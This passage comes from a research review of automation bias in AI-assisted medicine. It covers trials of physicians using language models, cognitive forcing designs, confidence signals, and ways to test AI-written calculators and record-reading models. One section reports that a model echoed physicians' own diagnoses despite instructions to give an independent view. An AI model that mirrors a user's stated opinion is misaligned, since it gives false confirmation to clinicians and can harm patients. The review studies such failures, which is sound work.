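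Yu and colleagues call a list that omits the patient's disease a biased response. When physicians received such a list, most of the benefit disappeared, and reading the model's reasoning did not help. The odds that a physician failed to improve were about 46 times as high as when the list included the disease. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to nearly 5,900, probably because almost nobody improved after a list without the disease, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

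Yu and colleagues conclude that biased outputs often mislead physicians. Their measure supports a weaker claim, because it groups unchanged answers with answers that got worse. A physician who started with the wrong disease, read a list of ten other wrong ones and stayed wrong counts the same as one who abandoned a correct diagnosis. Much of the effect therefore reflects a lack of help from lists that omit the correct disease.

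The physicians rated the model's information much lower when the disease was missing, but they gave those ratings after the researchers had revealed the true diagnosis. The low ratings therefore may not mean that the physicians had noticed the problem beforehand.

### Evidence from working clinics

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. Before seeing the specialist, two-thirds of the patients spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot on their phones. The chatbot then wrote a report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading it. Their consultations lasted 3.14 minutes with patients who had used the chatbot on their own and 4.41 minutes with those who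 had not used it.

Fifteen seconds leaves little time for checking, and the researchers had planned to look for signs of copying. They trained software to distinguish physicians' notes about chatbot patients from notes about other patients, but it did no better than chance. Physicians also recorded similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments for both groups. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that physicians were not directly adopting the chatbot's content.

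That seems too strong. The researchers displayed the report on the patient's phone so that physicians could not copy it into the record. The result is therefore little evidence about a tool inside the record, like the assistant that produced the 4.2%. Many of the physicians' notes were also incomplete. When physicians recorded a diagnosis, I calculate from the published percentages that it agreed with the chatbot's at least 92% of the time.

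Such high agreement could mean that physicians adopted the chatbot's view or that both were usually right. The trial did not separate right reports from wrong ones, so it cannot show what physicians did with wrong advice.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that recorded what clinicians did when the AI disagreed with them. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. About half had a tool called AI Consult in their record system. The tool ran GPT-4o on the record as the officer filled it in, and showed a red alert if the model classed something in the record as incorrect or harmful.

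Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. The researchers linked no serious harm to the tool, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

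A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0% and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified.

This looks much more like under-reliance than over-reliance. Officers rejected the advice outright 232 times, and at least 150 of those rejections were of sound advice, since the panel rated only 82 pieces of advice neutral or worse. They followed unsafe advice in at most 42 of the 1,000 cases. But the review covers only cases with a red alert, so it would not show whether officers missed problems because no alert appeared, as Skitka's students did when their monitoring aid gave no warning.

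*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of a nearly identical tool in the same network of clinics, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The clinics' operator, Penda Health, carried out that study with OpenAI and encouraged clinicians to use the tool, while the later trial added no incentives. The two results are compatible. Experts who read the officers' notes in the trial were also more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. Better decisions recorded in the notes may not measurably change patients' outcomes within two weeks, since treatment rarely fails in that time anyway.

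### Why laboratory error rates may not carry over

Wrong advice was far more common in the experiments than among the Kenyan alerts. Half the cases in the Pakistani trial had planted errors, and the Madrid copilot's main suggestion was wrong in 38% of consultations. If wrong advice cuts the share of correct diagnoses by 29 percentage points, as estimated for the Pakistani trial, the average loss is over 14 points when half the advice is wrong and 1.2 points when 4.2% of it is wrong.

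Complacency may also make rarer errors harder to catch. If the loss on each wrong case doubled to 58 points, the average loss at a 4.2% error rate would still be only 2.4 points, but that would mean about 2,400 extra wrong diagnoses over 100,000 consultations.

In practice, unlike in a written case, a patient can also mention a symptom that contradicts the advice, a test can come back negative, or a colleague can object. But physicians in a trial have time set aside for each case and know that someone will grade their answers. The Kenyan officers had no time set aside and did not expect to be graded, and they often ignored good advice. The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of advice than for predicting how many patients a tool will harm.

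### Learning from what happens to patients

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians adjust their trust in an AI system as they see how patients do. They ran two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 patients with a fictitious disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

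The classification was worthless, because both kinds of patient responded identically. In the first experiment, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient.

| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, "highly sensitive" patients | 89.3% | 78.3% |
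| Treated, "barely sensitive" patients | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "barely sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Physicians rated the reliability of the AI's classification only in the first experiment, after the last of the 60 patients. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, where 3 was neutral. The ratings had no significant relation to how often physicians gave the drug, another sign that people's stated trust is a poor guide to how much they rely on AI.

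Physicians' own choices were part of the problem, because they limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what would have happened without the drug. They could still compare treated patients across the two labels, about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 with the other label. Chance could easily make one group look better to a single physician, but it would favour each label equally often, so it cannot explain why 105 physicians rated the drug 18.5 points higher, on average, for the "highly sensitive" patients.

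Nobody had told the physicians that the classification might be wrong, and it can be reasonable to keep trusting a label after a few dozen noisy results. Their mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because they left about 19 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients untreated and saw them recover as often as the 11 or so who got the drug. They still rated the drug's effectiveness for these patients at 47 out of 100.

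It is less clear that the AI was responsible. Every physician saw labels attributed to an AI, so the experiments cannot show whether labels from another source would have misled them less. Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels not attributed to AI. The system in the physician experiments was not a language model, and it gave no explanation.

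### Readers without medical training

Patients usually have neither outcome data nor medical knowledge to check an answer against. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), a study by MIT researchers, examines how such readers judge medical answers. According to PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice*, the researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, answer medical questions, and four physicians assessed the accuracy of the answers. The final collection had 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate AI answers and 30 answers from doctors on an online health platform. About 300 people took part across the experiments.

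Readers who did not know the source gave accurate AI answers an average trust rating of 4.26, inaccurate ones 4.06 and doctors' answers 3.85. Completeness ratings followed the same order (4.03, 3.77 and 3.55). The gap in trust between accurate and inaccurate AI answers was about a fifth of a standard deviation, so accuracy made little difference to how trustworthy they seemed.

Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) adds in its headline that this holds even when the advice is wrong. The figures don't quite support that, because only the accurate AI answers earned significantly more trust than the doctors' answers, while the inaccurate ones earned about the same. The doctors' answers were also posts on a website, and patients might trust a doctor much more in a consultation. Participants said they would follow the inaccurate AI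 advice about as readily as the doctors' advice, but stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior.

### What experience and training change

In a 2026 experiment with nearly 800 participants, Xu and colleagues compared how lay people and physicians diagnosed skin conditions. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an AI system's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points from the same baseline, the explanations would help lay people on average if the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. But physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

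Experience seems to protect people mainly by giving them something to compare the advice with. In the mammography study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, though far from completely. When Vinas and colleagues tested physicians on a fictitious disease, the physicians had no relevant knowledge and made the same mistakes as the public. A senior physician may be in a similar position when an AI assistant gives her advice outside her specialty.

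Suspicion of AI does not by itself protect physicians from wrong advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) found that wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Radiologists, but not physicians with less expertise in the task, rated the AI-labelled advice as lower in quality.

The effect of training is harder to determine. In the earlier Pakistani trial, access to a model raised trained physicians' scores from 42.6% to 71.4%. In Goh and colleagues' American trial, where physicians had no such training, access to GPT-4 raised scores by only 2 points. Training may explain some of that difference, but the American physicians scored 74% without the model, so they had much less room to improve.

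Trained physicians also made both kinds of mistake. In the earlier Pakistani trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they failed to benefit from some of its good advice. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores. Everyone in both trials had taken the training, so neither trial can show whether it made physicians better at rejecting wrong advice. To find out, researchers would have to assign the training at random, record each physician's first answer, and then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

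## Ways of getting people to check

A hospital could try to get physicians to check AI-generated estimates before accepting them by asking for their own estimate first, delaying the AI's answer, marking its doubtful parts or printing a warning below it. It could also show arguments for and against the answer, split the reasoning into clearer steps or train physicians in AI, but the benefits of these three methods are still uncertain.

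A change meant to get people to check AI advice can make them less willing to accept any advice, or better at telling right advice from wrong. A study that measures only how often people accept wrong advice cannot distinguish these effects, because both reduce it.

### When less trust looks like better judgment

Suppose physicians disagree with an AI system on 100 cases, and in each case one of them is right. The physicians accept 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. The hospital then prints "AI can make mistakes" under every answer, which makes them a quarter less likely to accept anything. In this invented example, the results are:

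| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 60% | 45% |
| Cases right at the end, if half the advice is wrong | 60 | 57.5 |
| Cases right at the end, if a tenth of the advice is wrong | 76 | 59.5 |

Over-reliance falls by a quarter, but the physicians get fewer cases right. The drop in accuracy is small when half the advice is wrong and large when a tenth is. Experimenters often make half the advice wrong so that they have enough errors to study, which hides most of the harm from rejecting good advice.

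### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. The idea comes partly from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit framework, it works because copying an answer then saves people less effort.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers pictures of meals. The task was to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that had little. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right about the ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested removing another. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, in some cases with a statement of the AI's confidence. Others used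 one of three forcing designs:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to choose an answer first and could then change it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed it | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
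| All cases: chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing designs cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong. People with no AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

With forcing, people did much better when the AI was wrong, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. The percentages imply that they did slightly worse when the AI was right, with about 67% correct under forcing and 72% without, though a drop that small could be chance. Even if the drop is real, forcing made people much less likely to accept wrong advice and only a little less likely to accept right advice, so it did more than lower trust. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the small loss cancelled most of the large gain. At the same rates, people using an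 AI that was right 95% of the time would be about four percentage points less accurate with forcing than without it.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also rated these designs slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use the system, though those differences could be due to chance. People who trusted the AI more and liked using it more did worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose a design based on staff preferences might therefore pick one that helps them less.

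Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy mental effort, but that depends on the measure. Only those people improved significantly at finding a wholly correct replacement when the AI was wrong (from 2% to 11%). Both groups improved at choosing which ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy mental effort and from 9% to 26% for everyone else.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI advice on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites another experiment as evidence that forcing can make automation bias worse. That experiment, reported in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024),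 planted invented details in half of the language-model tasks it gave people. One of its forcing designs made them read the source document before they saw the rest of the task.

### Questions about a plan

Many AI systems now show a plan before carrying out a long task, and people can accept a bad plan as easily as a bad answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 online participants five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. Three of the five contained planted errors.

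One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. A second answered what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both, and a fourth got no questions. The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and the what-if group accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was significant (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. Participants nevertheless rated the what-if questions as more helpful.

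The study's adjusted analysis seems to contradict this. In the raw figures, people judged drafts most accurately with the assumption questions, followed by both kinds of question together, no questions, and the what-if questions alone. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and tasks, this order is reversed, and the odds of an accurate judgment with the assumption questions are less than half the odds with no questions. In the model, people also judged flawed drafts more accurately than sound ones, again the opposite of the raw figures.

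The simplest explanation is that the model counted inaccurate judgments as accurate ones. If so, the study would show that the assumption questions worked better than no questions. Ghosh and colleagues do not suggest this explanation, and until someone rechecks the analysis, the study is good evidence only that some questions work better than others. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which people were better at verifying and steering a data analysis when they could edit its assumptions and intermediate goals, so directing people's attention to assumptions may help.

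### Whose opinion comes first

Asking physicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is the forcing design that fits most easily into medicine, since it resembles asking for a second opinion. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to give its own analysis, then a table comparing its diagnoses with theirs and criticising each one.

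One group of 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group of 43 first answered using conventional resources such as medical reference sites, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI system.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored higher with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI first or second. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (interval 1.1 to 16). They also spent less time per case, an average of 631 seconds against 688, though that difference could also be chance.

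The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second, so some of their improvement could come from taking a second look. After they saw the AI's view, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring, ordinary access to GPT-4 had barely helped. The new system may have worked better because it made physicians submit the whole case, though these physicians also had more experience with AI.

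The trial is weak evidence on over-reliance because the researchers planted no errors. When an AI scores 87% and physicians alone score 75%, deferring to the AI usually helps, so the order that encourages more deference will tend to look better. The ranking could reverse if the AI's advice were wrong. In Xu and colleagues' study of skin diagnosis, physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

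Answering first also had a drawback that could not arise with the simulated AI Buçinca and colleagues used. A language model that reads the physician's opinion may repeat it. Everett and colleagues examined 58 of the cases, half from each group. Although the model had explicit instructions to ignore the physician's answers, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in its supposedly independent list in 48% of cases where it went second, compared with 3% where it went first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

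The 3% is surprisingly low given that those physicians had read the AI's list before writing their own, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the risk is clear enough, because if a physician believes an old diagnosis is current and tells the AI so, the AI's agreement is no evidence that she is right. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, raise the same concern about patients who tell a model which diagnosis they prefer.

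A hospital could use software to avoid most of this problem. The system would send the model only the case, hide the model's answer until the physician had entered her own, and then show both. Everett and colleagues did not test this combination. The system would also record her first answers, which the hospital needs to calculate RAIR and RSR.

### Showing how reliable an answer is

A system can also show the user how likely its answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues found that hedged wording helps if it matches the model's internal confidence. But in Park and colleagues' experiment, changing only the tone hardly affected agreement or trust.

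Confidence scores have the same limitation. In the meal experiment, people who saw a line such as "The AI is 60% confident" when the simulated AI was uncertain did no better than people who saw only an explanation.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), had more success with a signal from outside the model. The researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light worked like this:

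1. Three models from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software took the average.
2. If the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, the light was red.
3. If it was above that but below 100%, the light was orange.
4. If it was 100%, the light was green, with the standard safety warning still on the screen.

Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same group's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points. The published result combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it is unclear whether the signals helped physicians tell the two apart or mostly made them more cautious in a trial where half the advice was wrong.

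The errors may also have been unusually easy for the three models to detect, because the researchers inserted them. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which had also produced the recommendations. It would probably be worse at spotting its own mistakes, and models from other companies could make some of the same ones.

The trial combined a general accuracy figure with a signal about each case. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, suggests that the signal about each case was what helped. In a study of 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance, showing how the AI had done on similar past cases improved decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not. Overall accuracy is the same for every case, so it cannot help anyone decide which answers to doubt.

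It might help to tell the physician that the assistant got 31 of 50 stroke scores right for patients with conflicting diagnoses in their records. Someone would first have to check those 50 scores and decide which patients count as similar.

### Disclaimers, highlights and missing answers

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests disclaimers and extra clicks as ways to slow people down at important moments. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three measures of this general kind in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They gave 400 online workers two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

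One group saw ordinary advice, and a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. The third group saw advice with colours marking words that the model had generated with low confidence. The fourth group's advice left out the conclusion, so participants had to work out which answer it supported or do the last multiplication themselves.

On the logic questions, half the advice was wrong. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

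| Logic questions | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Conclusion left out | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three measures lowered acceptance of wrong advice, though the disclaimer's effect was borderline significant. (The figures for wrong advice include people who swapped one wrong answer for another.) Highlights and missing conclusions also appeared to lower acceptance of right advice, as a warning that reduces trust in everything would. Bo and colleagues measured discrimination by dividing the rate of accepting right advice by the rate of accepting wrong advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio (p = 0.04).

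The disclaimer was the same under every answer, so it is odd that it helped people tell the answers apart. It may have prompted some people to reread the argument. The result may also be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and the disclaimer had no such effect on the jar estimates. None of the three measures significantly changed how accurate people's final answers were.

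On the jar task, leaving out the final number made people less likely to accept helpful advice as well as harmful advice. If any movement towards the advice counts as acceptance, the rate fell from 85% to 57% for harmful advice and from 91% to 67% for helpful advice. People also spent much longer on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer. Some probably decided that finishing the calculation was not worth the trouble.

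Everyone in the experiment had to answer before seeing any advice, which is already a form of cognitive forcing. The disclaimer might therefore have a larger or smaller effect on people who normally go straight to the model. Bo and colleagues also doubt that its effect would last, because people learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

### Which words deserve a highlight

The highlights in that experiment marked tokens the model had given a probability below about 61%, with a stronger colour below about 37%. Such highlights show where the model could easily have written something else, which is often harmless. In a program for kidney function, the model might split its probability between "result" and "filtration_rate" as a variable name, so the name would be highlighted even though either would work. The model might also give a high probability to 0.7, the wrong constant for a man,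 because that number appears in the real equation. That dangerous error would then not be highlighted.

For code, another option is to use a separate program to estimate which tokens a programmer is most likely to need to change, and highlight those. This can flag a suspicious number without also flagging a choice between two good names. Bo and colleagues used token probability instead, but they call their method naive and acknowledge that earlier work found the likelihood of an edit to be the better guide. Their results are therefore evidence against highlighting by token probability, not against highlighting in general.

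If a program that highlights likely edits learns from programmers' past changes, it will learn only about the errors they noticed. Insecure encryption that runs normally, like the code in *Aware but Unprepared*, would leave few such changes to learn from.

Highlights can also make people dislike the system. Participants who saw them rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than participants who got ordinary advice did. Outside evidence can have the same effect. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that people were better at spotting a model's false statements when they had web search results to compare them with, but also rated the model lower. Those lower ratings were at least partly deserved, because people had discovered that the model was wrong.

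### Testing a program on known cases

Most of these measures prompt people to think harder about an answer or signal when to doubt it. People can also check code by watching what it does when it runs. In a small experiment by Ferdowsi and colleagues, all the programmers who failed to judge AI-written code properly lacked a live display of the values the code computed. A physician who can't read code can similarly test a program on data from patients whose correct results she already knows.

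CHADS₂, an older stroke-risk score, is short enough to show how. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke. Suppose a model writes this program:

```
def chads2(age, conditions):
    score = 0
    if age > 75:
        score += 1
    for c in ["heart failure", "high blood pressure",
              "diabetes", "stroke"]:
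        if c in conditions:
            score += 1
    return score
```

If the physician tries a typical patient, such as a woman of 80 with high blood pressure and diabetes, the program returns 3, which is correct. To test it properly, she should start with a patient who scores nothing and change one thing at a time, then try everything together:

| Test patient | Correct score | Program's score |
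|---|---|---|
| Age 74, no conditions | 0 | 0 |
| Age 75, no conditions | 1 | 0 |
| Age 74, heart failure | 1 | 1 |
| Age 74, high blood pressure | 1 | 1 |
| Age 74, diabetes | 1 | 1 |
| Age 74, earlier stroke | 2 | 1 |
| Age 80, all four conditions | 6 | 5 |

The second patient shows that the program leaves out people who are exactly 75, because it tests for "more than 75". The sixth patient shows that it gives one point for a stroke instead of two. A 75-year-old with an earlier stroke should score 3, but the program would give 1.

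The last patient tests whether the program adds the points together. A program that counted only the largest item would pass the first six tests if it had the right points and age limit. Seven patients can't rule out every fault, but the score has only 32 combinations of conditions and age group, so someone could test them all.

The physician can do this without knowing Python, but she has to understand the score. She also has to work out the expected results herself or take them from the score's published definition, because tests written by the model could repeat its mistake.

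These tests give the program a ready-made list of conditions, so they would not show whether it reads the hospital record correctly. To check that, she could run the complete program on a few real patients whose score she has already worked out by hand, including one whose record contains an old, mistaken diagnosis. This takes too long to repeat for every question, so it is practical only if the hospital tests one program and has the assistant reuse it.

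The experiments differ too much for their numbers to support a ranking, but the table sets out what each one found.

| Intervention | People tested | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, extra click or own answer first (Buçinca and colleagues) | 199 online workers | Followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64%; overall accuracy unchanged | Seemed more complex; may lose some good advice |
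| Questions about a plan's assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | 214 online participants | Less over-reliance than with what-if questions; no clear gain over no questions | An extra step, with no measurable increase in mental load |
| AI second instead of first (Everett and colleagues) | 70 physicians | Similar overall scores; no planted errors | The AI may echo the physician |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*) | 72 physicians | Scores 7.6 points higher; effect on discrimination unknown | Three models must rate every answer |
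| Record on similar cases (Wang) | 272 participants | Better decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong | Needs past cases with known answers |
| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | About 100 online workers | Better discrimination on logic questions only | Little time, but people may learn to ignore it |
| Highlights by token probability (Bo and colleagues) | About 100 online workers | Less over-reliance on logic questions; no clear gain in discrimination | More time and lower ratings |
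| Conclusion left out (Bo and colleagues) | About 100 online workers | Less over-reliance; no clear gain in discrimination | Much more time; good advice lost on estimates |
| Search results beside the answer (*Catch Me if You Search*) | Lay users | Better at spotting false statements | More to read; lower ratings |
| Live display of a program's values (Ferdowsi and colleagues) | 17 programmers | None of eight misjudged the code, against five of nine without the display | Needs inputs that expose the error |

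## Validation and human oversight in healthcare and other high-stakes work

Even if a hospital tests one program thoroughly and has the assistant reuse it, the physician still has to check each answer against the patient, and the hospital has to watch for problems that appear later, because these three checks catch different errors.

| When | What the check can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
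| Before use | Wrong formulas, constants, units and diagnosis codes | A mistake in one patient's record; anything that changes later |
| On each output | An answer that doesn't fit this patient, such as an old diagnosis counted as current | Plausible numbers; patients missing from a query |
| During use | Changes in the data, the patients or the model | Errors that nobody ever discovers |

### Testing a calculator or a query before use

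Suppose the hospital wants a program that estimates how well a patient's kidneys clear a drug. A common choice is the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for a man is

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kilograms / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL).

A reasonable test would go like this:

1. Compare the program with the published formula, constant by constant. The errors in MedCalc-Bench's reference programs are a reason not to trust a copy.
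2. Run it on typical patients whose results someone has worked out by hand.
3. Try boundary cases, such as an age at which a dosing rule changes, a missing weight or a creatinine of zero.
4. Enter the same patient in different units.
5. Run it on real records that a clinician has reviewed by hand, including some with old or conflicting entries.
6. Freeze the version that passes, and repeat the tests after any change.

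Step 4 matters most when a unit mix-up gives a believable answer. A 60-year-old man who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL has a creatinine clearance of about 52 mL per minute. If the record gives his weight as 154 pounds and the program reads that as kilograms, the result is 114, which would suggest healthy kidneys and could lead to an overdose. If the program instead misreads a creatinine of 133 micromoles per litre (the same amount as 1.5 mg/dL) as 133 mg/dL, the result is below 1, which any physician would question.

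A database query is harder to test because nobody knows the right answer for the whole hospital, and a sample of the records it returned can't show which patients it missed. Suppose the hospital has 100,000 patients, and a query for past heart attacks returns 2,000 patients and misses 500 others who had one. A random sample of 200 from the remaining 98,000 would contain about one of the missing patients. The clinician would find more by reading records that nearly matched, such as those of patients who take drugs often prescribed after a heart attack.

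An easier check is to ask whether the number of patients is believable. Girshovitz, Ambus and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records*, had a language model search the medical literature for how common a condition should be, then write tests that compared this figure with the database. In a set of intensive-care records, several diagnoses seemed almost absent among patients with heart failure because the database stored diagnosis codes without decimal points. A query for 401.9, a code for high blood pressure, finds nobody if the database has 4019. The records had passed ordinary data checks because the codes were present and looked valid.

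This method catches results near zero well but is poor at almost everything else. In each group of patients, 90% to 97% of the tests failed, including most of those with a correct expected figure, because patients in intensive care or a research programme differ from the general population. The expected figures were also unreliable, with 35% to 93% correct depending on the group. Girshovitz and colleagues caution that people may take the absence of a warning as proof that the data are sound, so they recommend reporting "inconclusive" separately from "passed".

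It also helps to give reviewers something other than code to approve. In Chen, Serapio and colleagues' *CohortFlow* (2026), a language model turns a request into a list of requirements, such as a laboratory value above some threshold, and ordinary software turns the list into a query. A physician who can't read SQL can still read the list and notice a wrong threshold. In one test, all 13 queries ran successfully, but people had written the lists. When a small model wrote them, about 73% of the details in the lists were right, and the lists included 81% of the details they should have, under strict marking that counted synonyms as errors.

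### Testing a model that reads records

To answer some questions, the model has to read the patient's record directly, so the hospital has no fixed program to approve. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested 14 open models on the records of 183 patients who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. The questions included which breast had the tumour and whether the patient had received drugs before surgery.

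An automatic marker graded 95.3% of 1,664 answers from Llama-3.1-70B, the most accurate model, as correct. An oncologist then reviewed the 78 answers marked wrong and found that 15 were correct, 15 had errors of no clinical importance, and 48 (2.9% of all answers) had clinically significant errors.

The rate in daily use could well be higher. The oncologist did not review answers that the marker had accepted, so any errors among them went uncounted. The researchers also dropped 242 of 1,927 questions because the oncologist answered them differently two months apart, and those were probably the hard ones. The model was also given a list of possible answers, which a physician typing a question wouldn't provide. Newer models may do better, but the hospital would have to test them on its own records to know.

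Saukkoriipi and colleagues also asked every question in two equivalent wordings. In 16 pairs, one wording got the right answer and the other got a clinically significant error. Rewording is therefore a useful test, especially since it needs no answer key, but it missed most errors. The published figures imply that the two answers disagreed in about 45 pairs, and that at least 25 of the 48 significant errors were in pairs whose answers agreed. If physicians saw only the answers on which both wordings agreed, the rate of significant errors would fall from 2.9% to about 1.5% at best.

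The study also gives a reason to freeze the approved version. When the researchers stored Llama-3.1-70B's internal numbers at a lower precision to save memory, its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 65.1%. Another, even more compact format reduced accuracy by only about three points. An IT department could make a change like this to save money, and the assistant's answers would remain just as fluent. The approved version therefore has to include the model, its settings and its instructions as well as any code.

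Short trials can't establish that errors are rare. A system that is wrong 3% of the time would get through 100 test questions without an error about one time in 20. Averages also hide bad failures. In Feier, Kocaman and colleagues' *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 on 690 difficult medical scenarios but scored zero on at least one of them.

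### Errors that get past the reviewer

Whatever errors remain after testing, someone has to catch them one output at a time. The number that get through depends on two rates:

remaining error rate = error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss.

For illustration, take 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 3%, close to the Finnish figure, so that 30 are wrong.

| Share of errors reviewers catch | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
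|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 3 |
| 65% | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| 35% | 10.5 | 19.5 |

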